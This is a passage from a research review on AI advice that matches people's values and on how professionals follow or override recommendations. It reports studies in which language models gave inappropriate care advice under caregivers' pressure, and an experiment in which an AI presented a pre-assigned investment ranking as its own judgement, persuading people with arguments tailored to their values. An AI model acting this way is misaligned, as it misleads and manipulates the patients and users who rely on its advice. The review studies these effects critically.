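| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 20.2% | 44.4% | 51.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 22.9% | 70.2% | 62.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 34.4% | 37.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 46.1% | 74.9% | 83.3% |

Whether caregivers asked for inferior care affected how often they got inappropriate advice much more than their style of speaking did. These figures average all five styles, so they don't isolate the effect of invoking values. Among caregivers who asked for inferior care, every model gave inappropriate advice most often to those who stressed practical limits. In one conversation, a parent asked for acid-suppressing medicine for a healthy baby who often spat up. Claude Sonnet 5 offered to prescribe the medicine in its second reply, but also explained the risks and doubtful benefit.

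The true effect may be smaller than the table suggests. Two medical trainees reviewed 30 matched pairs of conversations. One found inappropriate advice 20 percentage points more often when the caregiver asked for it, and the other found it 16.7 points more often. The automatic judge found a difference of 46.7 points in the same pairs. Part of the gap between the judge and the trainees arose because the researchers had picked neutral conversations that the judge had already passed, and the trainees found problems in eight of them. With so few pairs, chance could also explain some of the difference each trainee found.

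Mishra and colleagues then took 112 of the cases about older people and had either the patient or an adult child make the same request. Inappropriate advice rose above the neutral level by about the same amount whether the patient asked (35.4 points) or the child did (33.4 points). In the conversations with an adult child who wanted inferior care, only 12.6 per cent of the replies where the advice first became inappropriate included a question about the patient's own wishes or a suggestion to check them.

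The person reading a justification may therefore not be the person whose values count. Explaining why a treatment fits a daughter's idea of good care does not show that it suits her father. Mishra and colleagues also instructed the models to put the patient's care first and to explain why a requested action was inappropriate. In the children's cases, after a request for inferior care, these instructions reduced Claude Sonnet 5's rate of inappropriate advice from 64.8 to 48.4 per cent, but made little difference for GPT-5.6 Sol or Qwen 3 8B.

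### Making a false account of fit easier to catch

The caregiver experiment measured bad advice, but it didn't measure false accounts of how advice fits someone's values. Justifiable AI could produce such accounts even without pressure, because its language model is tasked with generating arguments for whatever the other system recommends. A fluent model can cite some value in favour of almost any treatment. If it has been told that Hal loves food, it can support a recommendation of palliative care by mentioning his appetite, or a recommendation of chemotherapy by mentioning the extra months of family dinners.

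A conditional justification leaves less room for this. A system could use the numbers from the first table to tell Alice that palliative care is better if she prefers four fairly comfortable months to eight difficult ones, and that chemotherapy is better if she most wants to be alive in month six. The system doesn't have to guess her values or agree with her, and she decides which condition applies. The forecasts could still be wrong, but she would know which ones her choice depended on.

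Hospitals could also test a system before using it by keeping the medical facts the same and changing only the patient's stated values. When a change should favour a different treatment, the system should either change its recommendation or report that the original treatment now fits the patient's values poorly. If Hal and Sal, who have different values, both get a persuasive argument that the same treatment suits them perfectly, neither should rely on it.

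## Experiments on AI advice that matches or opposes a person's values

Seeing how a treatment fits his values helps a patient choose, but he may still not prefer, trust or follow advice that shows him the fit. Researchers have tested these reactions mostly outside medicine. In most of the experiments, people compared AI advisors whose advice matched their values to different degrees, or discussed a choice with one. A large trial also asked people two to three weeks later whether they had acted on a chatbot's advice.

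### Matching the decision and matching the reasons

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) say advice has "decision alignment" if it recommends the option a person's values favour, and "reason alignment" if the reasons behind it appeal to those values. Advice can have either without the other. If a loan officer agrees with a model's recommendation to refuse a loan but objects that the model counted the applicant's race, the advice has decision alignment without reason alignment.

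Suppose Evan cares more about the people close to him than about personal success, and asks a chatbot whether to take the evening work. It could give him four kinds of answer:

| | Reasons that appeal to care for others | Reasons that appeal to personal success |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the work down | Your father needs you in the evenings (matches both) | You will do better in your day job if you are rested (matches the decision only) |
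| Take the work | The money will help you look after your father (matches the reasons only) | You will get the loan sooner (matches neither) |

Park and colleagues recruited 121 people in the United States and Britain, who filled in a 21-item version of Schwartz's values questionnaire. They then read eight everyday dilemmas in which values from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle conflicted. In four, concern for others conflicted with achievement, as when someone has to choose between a best friend's 30th birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. In the other four, self-direction conflicted with conformity or security, as when someone considers leaving a career in finance for an art residency.

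Three AI advisors, distinguished only by colour, answered each dilemma side by side. For each participant, one advisor always matched both their decision and their reasons, another always matched only the decision, and the third always matched only the reasons. After reading the replies, participants chose which advisor they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision.

The researchers used the questionnaire to infer which decision matched each person's values. If someone scored higher on benevolence than on achievement, the researchers treated going to the party as the matching decision. That person might still have stayed at home to work, because a general ranking of values doesn't determine every choice.

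### Which advisor people wanted to ask

Participants chose the advisor that matched only their reasons 40 per cent of the time, the one that matched both their reasons and their decision 31 per cent, and the one that matched only their decision 29 per cent. The differences between the reasons-only advisor and each of the others were statistically significant. Park and colleagues suggest that people may ask for advice partly to hear an alternative, and may welcome one based on what they care about.

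This result does not establish that people care more about reasons than decisions. The best test of whether reasons matter compares the advisor that matched both a person's decision and their reasons with the one that matched only the decision, because these two always recommended the same option. People chose them about equally often. Participants may not have noticed much difference between the two advisors. In a pretest, other readers could usually tell which value a reply appealed to, but when two replies recommended the same option, they rated the difference between the reasons at only 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5.

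The advisor that matched people's values only in its reasons recommended a different option from the one that matched them in both its reasons and its recommendation, and people preferred the option that their values did not favour. The experiment had no advisor that matched in neither, so it can't show whether people would have liked that option just as much if the reasons given for it hadn't matched their values. It is good evidence that people don't simply want an advisor to confirm the choice their values favour, but weaker evidence that they want the advisor's reasons to reflect their values.

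The participants' values suggest another explanation. Of the 121 participants, 88 per cent put concern for others above achievement and power, so in half of the dilemmas the reasons-only advisor usually gave them unselfish reasons to choose the more self-interested option. For example, it told them to take a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics because they could press for better conduct from inside. They may have wanted a fresh perspective, or they may have liked having a respectable reason to do what tempted them. The preference for this advisor was stronger in these dilemmas than in the ones about self-direction, which fits the second explanation slightly better.

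People's own accounts don't settle the question. When 95 participants explained why they preferred one advisor overall, the most common reason, given by 31, was that it matched their own thinking, values or choices. These 31 were split almost evenly among the three advisors.

The dilemmas were also an unusual selection. The researchers started with 200 everyday dilemmas from an existing collection and used two language models to identify the conflicting values in each. One model placed the values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle in 57 cases, and the other in 49. Most of the rest involved neighbouring values, such as caring for one person and being fair to everyone. Evan's conflict, between helping his father now and earning more for the two of them, might be closer to these neighbouring-value dilemmas.

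### Using the same advisors for new tasks

In the next part of the experiment, participants imagined six new tasks:

- settling a disagreement with someone close to them
- answering a hostile comment
- apologising to a friend
- dividing $1,000 among charities
- choosing which job candidates to take forward
- moderating an online forum

For each task, participants said which advisor, if any, they would consult and which they would let act for them. They also read five friends' requests for advice and chose whether to write a reply themselves or edit an advisor's draft.

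In the new tasks, people no longer preferred the reasons-only advisor. Compared with the first part, choices shifted by 12.9 percentage points from that advisor to the one that matched both. The advisor that matched both led by only 6 points, which could have been due to chance.

People often turned down all three advisors. They did so 12 per cent of the time when choosing whom to consult, 27 per cent when an advisor would write a draft, and 38 per cent when it would act on their behalf. They were almost as reluctant to let an advisor handle a personal message (37 per cent) as to let it make decisions about other people (40 per cent).

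Park and colleagues measured how strongly each participant ranked one of the competing values above the other, then divided participants into thirds. Refusals to consult any advisor rose from 5 per cent in the third with the weakest priorities to 17 per cent in the third with the strongest, and refusals of a draft rose from 16 to 41 per cent. Strength of priorities was not significantly linked to refusals to let an advisor act, which were common in every group. People with strong priorities may feel they already know what to do. If so, the people whose values are easiest to match may have the least use for an advisor that matches them. The analysis was exploratory, though, and strong priorities may go along with other traits that make people wary of AI.

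The experiment cannot show that greater autonomy caused the shift between advisors, because the two parts differed in other ways. In the first part, people read the advice and had to pick an advisor. In the second, they faced new situations, could refuse, and had to guess what each advisor would say. Someone who enjoys reading an unexpected argument may prefer a more predictable advisor when they can't see the advice before choosing. The comparison between consulting and acting is fairer because it used the same six tasks, but the choices were still hypothetical. No advisor sent a message or gave away money, and participants never had to carry out a decision.

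### Similar values, trust and changes of mind

Earlier experiments tested whether people trust an AI system more if it seems to share their values. In *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) had 89 people imagine rescuing a hostage from a building with help from five AI agents. All the agents recommended the same protective gear, but each added suggestions that promoted a different two of the participant's ten values. These pairs ranged from the two values that mattered most to the participant to the two that mattered least.

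This did not work as planned, because participants saw the second agent as more similar to themselves than the first. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore ignored the intended order and compared how similar each agent seemed with how much people trusted it. The correlation was moderate, at 0.46, where 1 would mean the two rankings agreed perfectly. More than 72 per cent of participants chose to enter the building with the agent they had rated highest on both measures.

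The correlation doesn't show that similar values produce trust. Participants rated similarity and trust one after the other, right after hearing an agent's suggestions. Someone who liked the suggestions could have rated both highly. For example, a cautious person might trust an agent because it gave careful advice and then conclude that it shared her values.

In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave participants dilemmas about allocating kidneys to patients. Some participants received no AI recommendations, while others received them from an AI with ethical values similar to or different from their own. When participants disagreed with the AI, they changed their decisions more often if its values were similar to theirs. However, the AI with different values had a larger overall effect on decisions.

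*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) helps to explain this through a different kind of similarity, whether a system makes humanlike mistakes. It compared equally accurate systems, some of which went wrong on questions that most people find hard and others on questions that most people find easy. The 901 participants estimated ages from photographs, or predicted whether defendants would reoffend or whether people on speed dates wanted to meet again. They were more likely to accept opposing advice from the system with humanlike mistakes, but the other system opposed them more often, so it had more chances to change their minds.

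Both results can be true, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a doctor judges 100 cases. An AI system with values similar to hers disagrees with her in 10 cases and changes her mind in 4, while a system with dissimilar values disagrees in 50 and changes her mind in 10. The dissimilar system changes more decisions, but the similar one changes her mind in 40 per cent of disagreements, compared with 20 per cent for the dissimilar one. A hospital that counted only changed decisions would miss this difference and conclude that similar values reduce an AI system's influence.

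Similarity can also mislead people about an AI's quality. In the experiments on mistakes, participants wrongly rated the humanlike system as more accurate. The system that made different mistakes improved their decisions slightly more, and could have improved them much further if they had accepted more of its correct advice. The kidney dilemmas had no known correct answers, so nobody could say whether the people who changed their minds had chosen better.

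Narayanan and colleagues attribute the effect in their experiment to the values reflected in the AI's recommendations, not to people perceiving the AI as similar to them. People may therefore give more weight to an advisor with similar values without recognising it as similar. If so, asking them how similar an advisor seems, as Mehrotra and colleagues did, would miss some of its influence.

### Arguments adapted to a person's life and values

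The same recommendation can come with arguments that suit one listener better than another. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested how much this matters in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, a study of 240 Americans who had invested in shares. Participants ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI system, and ranked them again. The researchers used figures from real companies but hid the names, and they chose companies that investors could reasonably rank in any order.

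The researchers assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings in advance, regardless of what the participant thought, and instructed it to present the ranking as its own judgement. For half of the participants, the AI also received their age, occupation, income, household and values, and tied its arguments to these details, such as a person's wish to "own something that lasts". Separately, for half of the participants, the researchers matched the AI's manner of speaking to the person's personality.

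| | General arguments | Tailored arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Trusted its performance (0 to 7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| Trusted its morals (0 to 7) | 4.98 | 5.05 |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. Tailored arguments therefore changed people's rankings without noticeably changing what they thought of the AI or its advice. A company that monitored its chatbot through users' ratings would probably miss this effect. Matching the AI's manner of speaking had no reliable effect on people's rankings or on their opinions of the AI and its advice.

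The researchers had assigned the rankings in advance, so the AI's ranking was no more likely than any other to suit a participant's values. The AI could still appeal to those values to defend whichever ranking it was given. People who moved towards its ranking were therefore not, on average, moving towards the one that fitted them best. Justifiable AI carries the same risk of using people's values to persuade them to accept a recommendation that doesn't fit those values best.

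Participants who disagreed most with the AI at the start moved furthest towards its ranking, partly because they had further to go. They also rated its advice as less correct than other participants did. They may have been swayed by arguments they only half believed, or accepted some points and rejected others. Beginners and intermediate investors felt more influenced than experienced ones. They also changed their rankings more often (52.0 against 38.6 per cent), but chance could explain that difference.

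The tailored arguments mixed values with facts such as age and income, so the experiment can't show how much the values contributed. Participants also didn't invest any money, and a person may rank a company first without becoming more willing to buy its shares. Participants' ratings of how likely they would be to invest in each company moved towards the AI's ranking by about the same amount with general arguments as with tailored ones.

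*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice from an AI that justified it badly. In the paper's own trial, 992 people discussed relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. One version of the model remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of the person's answers to a long survey, and a third had neither. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the model seemed more than personal information did, but people's openness to its advice varied with the kind of personalisation. Here too, people's opinion of an AI advisor and their response to its advice did not always change together.

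### Whether people follow a chatbot's advice, and whether it helps

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports the best evidence on what people do after getting AI advice, a trial by the UK AI Security Institute. In July 2025, 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal problem with health, work or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies or interests.

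Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group, who had discussed a hobby. Part of the higher figure may therefore reflect how readily people act on, or say they have acted on, almost any suggestion from a chatbot. The difference of 16 percentage points better indicates the effect of discussing a personal problem, although advice about a hobby may be easier to follow.

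The researchers also varied the model's instructions. Telling it to give concrete, actionable advice made no detectable difference to how many people followed the advice, but this was a weak test because the instruction only slightly increased the amount of advice in the conversations. Giving the model personal information about people's circumstances, well-being and problems raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. This may have been because the advice was easier to carry out. The trial did not measure people's values, so it can't show how many of those who ignored the advice did so because of a value conflict.

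Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. A language model graded the stakes of the main piece of advice in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62 per cent reported following the advice. But the researchers did not assign people to problems or stakes, and most of the conversations were about fairly minor matters.

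Following the advice brought no clear benefit. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but by the follow-up the groups did not differ. People who followed the advice improved more than those who did not, but this was just as true in the hobby group, so those who followed it may already have been more motivated to change their lives. Personal information slightly improved well-being at the follow-up, but only to the level of the hobby group.

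These are averages after one conversation with a single model, GPT-4o, which dates from 2024 and is now old. A general well-being score could also miss the benefits of some advice. Someone who leaves a bad job might feel anxious after two weeks but be glad of it in a year. All the figures for following advice are self-reported, and some people may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

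### When preference, trust and action disagree

Trust rose with perceived similarity in the hostage experiment, but tailored arguments did not raise it in the investment experiment. This may be because people in the hostage experiment rated five agents and could compare them, whereas each investor talked to only one AI. Investors could also find an argument relevant to their lives without deciding that the AI shared their values. This is one reason to measure trust and influence separately.

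Willingness to take advice is poor evidence that someone would hand over the decision. People often refused to let an advisor act for them, while three-quarters of those in the British trial said they had followed a chatbot's advice. A person who follows advice still decides when and how to act, and can stop halfway. They can also ignore most of the suggestions from a 20-minute conversation and act on one.

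For Evan, the investment experiment is the most worrying. A chatbot that knew about his father could tell Evan that the evening work is a way of looking after his father, and Evan might well take the job. He would then find the option acceptable, which is one of the conditions for being able to act on an explanation. But his father would still be alone in the evenings, and the argument would have persuaded Evan just as well whether or not the extra money made up for that.

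## How professionals follow, adjust or override recommendations

When Evan takes a chatbot's advice, he answers mainly to himself and his father. Doctors, ward managers and social workers get recommendations about other people. They often have information that the system lacks, and an employer may ask them to justify what they did. Many recommendations also have several parts, so the choice is rarely yes or no.

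### Partial following

Partial following means acting on some parts of a recommendation while changing, postponing or rejecting the rest. Suppose five doctors respond to a system's recommendation to immediately give a patient with low blood pressure 500 millilitres of fluid and a small dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

| Doctor | Plan beforehand | What the doctor did | Full match? | Match on either part? | Did the recommendation change anything? |
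|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fluid only | Fluid only | No | Yes | No |
| B | Neither | Fluid now, vasopressor in two hours if needed | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | Vasopressor only | Fluid only | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | Both | Both | Yes | Yes | No |
| E | Fluid only | Both, with half the vasopressor | Only if dose is ignored | Yes | Yes |

A hospital that counted only full matches would credit the system for doctor D's decision, even though D had already made the same plan, and would miss B and C, whose patients got different treatment because of the system. Counting a match on either part would not distinguish between the five doctors. Only the last column measures influence, and filling it in requires knowing what each doctor had planned beforehand.

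*SimClinician* (2025), a testbed for simulating how psychologists work with AI, gives clinicians only three possible responses, which are to accept, override or defer. These may be enough for a single diagnosis, but they don't cover doctor B, who accepts one part of the recommendation and defers the other.

### Twenty-four clinicians and a model for treating sepsis

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians from one American hospital system use real treatment recommendations for sepsis, a condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Fluids and vasopressors are standard treatments, but doctors disagree about how much to give and which to start first.

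The researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician, a well-known model, using the records of 18,143 patients. It sorts a patient's condition into one of 750 states. For each state, it estimates which of 25 actions would give the best chance of survival over the whole stay. Each action combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The model makes a new recommendation every four hours. Nobody knew whether its recommendations were right, and critics had pointed to biases in how researchers evaluate such models, so agreeing with it was not necessarily good.

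Each clinician thought aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from hospital records. They decided the first case without AI and saw a text recommendation with no explanation for the second. For the third, a feature attribution chart showed the five measurements that most influenced which state the patient was placed in. For the fourth, another chart ranked five possible treatments by the model's score and showed how often doctors had chosen each. The researchers deliberately picked cases in which the model's recommendation differed from what doctors usually did.

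| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice as the model on both treatments | 33% | About 42% |
| Same choice as most senior doctors in the study, deciding without AI | 63% | 50% |

A third of decisions matched the model before anyone had seen its recommendation, so most of the 42 per cent agreement would probably have occurred anyway. The AI may still have influenced decisions in a way that only the second row shows. Clinicians using it moved away from the usual choice, but mostly not to the model's. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that differed from the senior doctors' majority, only 6 fully matched the recommendation. With 24 decisions in each condition, these shifts could be due to chance, and they led the researchers to look more closely at what people had said.

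### Ignore, negotiate, consider, rely

The transcripts showed four patterns.

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made their own decision every time |
| Negotiate | 12 | Chose which parts to follow |
| Consider | 3 | Followed or rejected the whole recommendation, depending on the case |
| Rely | 2 | Followed at least some of it every time |

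The negotiators agreed with the model about fluids or about vasopressors, but not both, in 14 of their 36 decisions with AI. They considered the recommended dose in 12, and usually rejected it. One doctor had no objection to a small dose of vasopressor but would have started with fluids and added the drug within a couple of hours if the fluids didn't work. Another agreed with the general plan and was glad to let the system set the amount of fluid because that was "one less decision" to make. Negotiators ignored the model half the time, yet they rated it more useful than the other clinicians did (4.6 against 2.8 out of 7).

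The model sometimes affected even the clinicians who ignored it. One gave fluids as planned but thought harder about vasopressors than usual. Seniority did not explain the patterns, since both clinicians who relied on the model were senior doctors. But each clinician made only three AI-assisted decisions, so some might have fallen into another group on another day.

Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of the four to appropriate reliance. But the model scored each combination of fluid and vasopressor as a package. A doctor who follows only the fluid recommendation has chosen a different one of the 25 actions, and the recommended action's score doesn't apply to it. The loss may be small, since the model often gave several actions similar scores, but a doctor who sees only the top recommendation can't tell whether it is.

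Guidelines make it easier to judge whether people follow the right parts of a recommendation. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote plans for a total of 200 scenarios and revised them after reading an AI system's recommendations. They often accepted only some of the suggestions, and their adherence to guidelines rose from 50.5 to 70.0 per cent. Plan ratings improved in 51 scenarios and worsened in 6. In 4 per cent of scenarios, the physicians added an inappropriate test or treatment. Following only part of a recommendation can therefore work well, at least as measured by guidelines, which don't include what a particular patient wants.

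### Why explanations raised confidence but not agreement

Clinicians in the sepsis study rated the AI's effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher on a seven-point scale with the feature attribution chart than with the text alone, and its usefulness 0.83 points higher. Their agreement with the AI stayed at about 42 per cent whichever display they saw. Their confidence in their chosen treatment did not change significantly either, so they thought the AI had helped more without becoming measurably more confident in their decisions. Some of the rise in their ratings of the AI may have come from practice, because everyone saw the displays in the same order.

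The chart explained why the model had put a patient in a particular state, a step few clinicians were disputing, but not why that state called for one treatment over another. A doctor deciding which half of a recommendation to follow needs reasons for each half. One clinician could not see why a low level of urea in the blood would be a reason to start fluids and not vasopressors, and went against the recommendation.

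No chart could have resolved the other objections. Eleven clinicians said they would want to examine the patient, for instance by raising the legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help, and the model had no such information. Eight expected the AI to repeat the treatment guidelines and distrusted it when it didn't. Some of the doses were also implausibly small, and one doctor compared 75 millilitres over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". These small doses resulted from how the researchers had grouped the doses.

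The same group's later work suggests that information can influence a decision without producing agreement. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave 25 doctors training in intensive care four complicated sepsis cases and varied what the AI displayed. For one patient, every display mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those 12 prescribed them. One of the six doctors who had no AI considered them.

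For another patient, a list of unusual features included a history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluids. Four of the five doctors who saw the list checked the heart more closely, concluded that the problem had resolved, and felt able to give more fluid, the opposite of what the model would have suggested. Researchers who only counted how often doctors accepted recommendations would record this as a failure, even though the list had led the doctors to something worth checking, as a good explanation should. A list of the features that made the patient typical had no visible influence on anyone. These groups are small, but they show why researchers should look at how people reach a decision as well as whether it matches the model's.

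### Explanations that draw the eye

Explanations may change only where people look. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a system that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off when the ward will have too many staff. Twelve ward managers or their deputies and four nurses wore eye-tracking glasses while they accepted or declined six suggestions with explanations and six without.

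| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the advice | 18.7% | 23.8% |
| Share of viewing time on the shift plan | 73.2% | 65.3% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decisions (1 to 7) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

The changes in viewing time were statistically significant, and the other two were not. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that people treated the explanations as reassurance and checked the plan less. This would be worrying, because a manager would notice a bad suggestion by checking the plan. But extra text takes time to read, which would raise the first row and lower the second even if people checked as carefully as before. The study also did not score the suggestions as good or bad, so it can't show whether anyone missed a mistake.

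The explanations contained little detail. A typical one, "reduction of overstaffing", gave the aim of a change but nothing a manager could dispute. Three participants overlooked the explanations. Five said that explanations made them more willing to act on the advice, but acceptance barely changed. This is a reason to be cautious about interviews that ask professionals how an explanation would affect them.

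*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian critical care about a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. The interviewees saw correct warnings with explanations from two methods, which sometimes named different causes. This disagreement bothered them little. Six said they cared more about accurate predictions than accurate explanations, and one senior nurse would take a warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". Twelve described explanations as a prompt to review the patient or as one of many things to weigh.

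Clinicians need little trust to act on an alert, because they can go to the bedside and find out whether something is wrong. They need more trust to follow a recommended dose. One senior doctor would let the tool decide which patients to see first but not which drugs to give them. Clinicians may therefore need a better explanation for a treatment than for an alert, even if the systems are equally accurate. Every warning the interviewees saw was correct, so the interviews can't show how people would cope with conflicting explanations of a false alarm. The interviewees expected to need explanations less as they gained experience with a tool, but nobody followed them over time to check.

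Trust alone may not determine whether professionals follow a recommendation. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians for *Clinicians' Voice*. Some were uneasy about taking responsibility for a decision even when they trusted the AI enough.

### What hospital teams and Watson for Oncology disagreed about

IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose hidden value judgements worried McDougall, shows more clearly why professionals reject recommendations, because hospitals compared its advice with their own case by case. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer at a Korean hospital. For 41.5 per cent of patients, the hospital's team chose a treatment that Watson listed as "recommended". Agreement rises to 87.7 per cent if treatments listed as "for consideration"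 also count, because in 30 of the 38 disagreements the team had picked a treatment that Watson classed as a suitable alternative.

The paper gives reasons for all 38, which fall roughly into these groups:

| Reason | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the patient | 2 | A drug combination had worked well for the patient before, so the team used it again |
| Local practice | 19 | After surgery, the team used a drug called S-1, while Watson usually recommended chemotherapy with radiation, as in the United States |
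| Local practice, cost or both | 11 | The team chose other drugs for tumours with the HER2 protein; Korean insurance did not cover some of Watson's combinations |
| Patient preference | 3 | The patient wanted to join a clinical trial |
| Cost | 3 | The patient refused a drug that insurance did not cover |

The boundaries between the rows are uncertain. Nine of the patients in the second row were older or had a complicated medical history, so evidence about the patient mattered there too. Refusing a drug over its cost is also ambiguous, and only the test for value conflict could show the underlying reason.

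More detail about how Watson ranked treatments would have resolved few of these disagreements, since it would not have made an insurer pay or a patient give up a trial. It would have been more useful to tell the team briefly that the rankings followed the practice of one New York cancer centre and did not account for Korean insurance. The team could then have seen at once which recommendations to set aside.

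Aikemu, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, found 91 per cent agreement between Watson and doctors for 250 patients in Shanghai, counting both of Watson's favourable categories. The hospital told Watson's developers about the disagreements. Watson had recommended standard chemotherapy for patients over 80, but the doctors preferred to treat them less aggressively, and the developers changed the recommendation within the month. Agreement then rose for most kinds of treatment, although it fell for some treatments among the last 50 patients.

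Rising agreement is good if the doctors were right about patients over 80, but agreement would rise just as much if Watson had learned to copy a bad local habit. The Shanghai team also made its decisions without seeing Watson's, so the study measured disagreement rather than overrides. Some of those doctors might have decided differently if they had read the recommendation first.

### Limits of authority in child welfare screening

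Clinicians in the hospital studies were largely free to disagree, but social workers who use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool are less free to do so. Since 2016, this model has helped a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. It gives each report a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later place the child outside the home. A call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or more, a supervisor who doesn't want an investigation has to go through an override process.

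For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours with nine call screeners and four supervisors. How much the workers relied on the model's score depended partly on information they had about a family that the model lacked, and on what they thought the model could do. It also depended on pressure from the organisation and on whether the model's target matched their own aims, which, unlike the first two factors, don't concern the quality of the prediction.

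The same decision can therefore mean different things at different scores. A supervisor who approves an investigation at a score of 17 has probably judged that the family needs one. At 18, she may have made the same judgment, or she may disagree but decide that the case isn't worth the extra procedure. Both would appear as accepted recommendations in the records. If she does disagree, a better explanation would not give her more authority to act on her judgment.

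A lack of time can also limit how workers use these tools. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a study of another child welfare agency, 16 of 20 interviewees could not use their tools as intended because of constraints such as heavy caseloads. Completing one assessment properly meant interviewing foster parents, relatives and teachers.

### When the model and the worker have different goals

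A worker may also accept that a score is accurate and still have good reason not to follow it. The risk that a child will end up in care is not the same as the good an investigation would do. Suppose one child has a 60 per cent risk of serious harm, and an investigation would reduce it only to 58 per cent because the family already gets regular visits. Another child has a 30 per cent risk, which an investigation would halve. A team with time for one visit should choose the second child, although the first has the higher score. (The percentages are invented.)

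*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides evidence that something like this happens. In a randomised trial with 4,681 participants in one American county, teams of social workers could consult a similar risk score for some reported families but not for others. They looked at the score in at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available. Children in the group with the score later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, and the overall number of investigations did not increase.

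The teams did not achieve this by obeying the score, and they did not investigate more of the children it rated high risk. Their notes suggest that they spent less effort piecing together a family's history and more on what had recently changed. Grimon and Mills think the workers were considering how much each investigation would help. They also estimate that investigating strictly by score would have produced worse results, but they had to infer this because legal and practical obstacles prevented them from including a group in which decisions were made without human judgement.

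This is the strongest evidence here that professionals can benefit from a recommendation they don't simply follow, because the researchers randomly assigned access and measured harm with hospital records that the workers did not control. Measuring only how often workers followed the score would have missed the benefit.

Workers may also reject a score because they think it is unfair. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that workers' decisions reduced the racial disparities in the Allegheny tool's scores, whether or not they intended to. One worker discounted old records, arguing that a prison term served a decade earlier was not relevant to a family's present situation. This could be a judgement about what predicts harm, which data on families could test, or about what is fair to hold against a parent, which data could not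 settle.

### When an override is a failure of the explanation

Singh, Gupta and colleagues cite a review in which doctors overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of medication alerts. They argue that each override shows what an expert would prefer for that patient, and that many people are wrong to treat such figures as proof that the systems have failed. Both interpretations are too general. For example, a doctor who dismisses her thirtieth alert of the day without reading it has expressed no preference about the drug.

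An override is a failure of the explanation if the recommendation was better for the person it concerned, the professional was free to follow it, and a better explanation would have led them to do so. Otherwise, the override has another cause. An explanation can also fail when a professional follows a bad recommendation that the explanation should have helped them catch.

| Override | Likely verdict | What would confirm it |
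|---|---|---|
| A doctor withholds fluid after an ultrasound that the model never saw | The doctor is doing the job | The scan result, and a new recommendation that includes it |
| A doctor rejects a sound recommendation because the chart doesn't connect the blood test to the treatment | The explanation failed | Other doctors follow it when the explanation makes the connection |
| A hospital team avoids a drug that insurance won't cover | The system lacks local information | The insurer's rules |
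| A social worker passes over a high score because a visit would change little | The worker and the model have different goals | Results for similar families with and without a visit |
| A ward manager declines every suggestion on a busy morning | Lack of time | Whether she accepts more of them on quiet days |

To apply this to real decisions, an organisation would have to record more than whether a professional accepted or rejected the recommendation. It would also need their plan before they saw the recommendation, what they did about each part of it and when, and a brief reason. Asking for all this every time would be a nuisance, so a hospital could ask for it in a random sample of cases. Someone would need to check the stated reasons, since it is easy to write "clinical judgement" whatever the real reason was.

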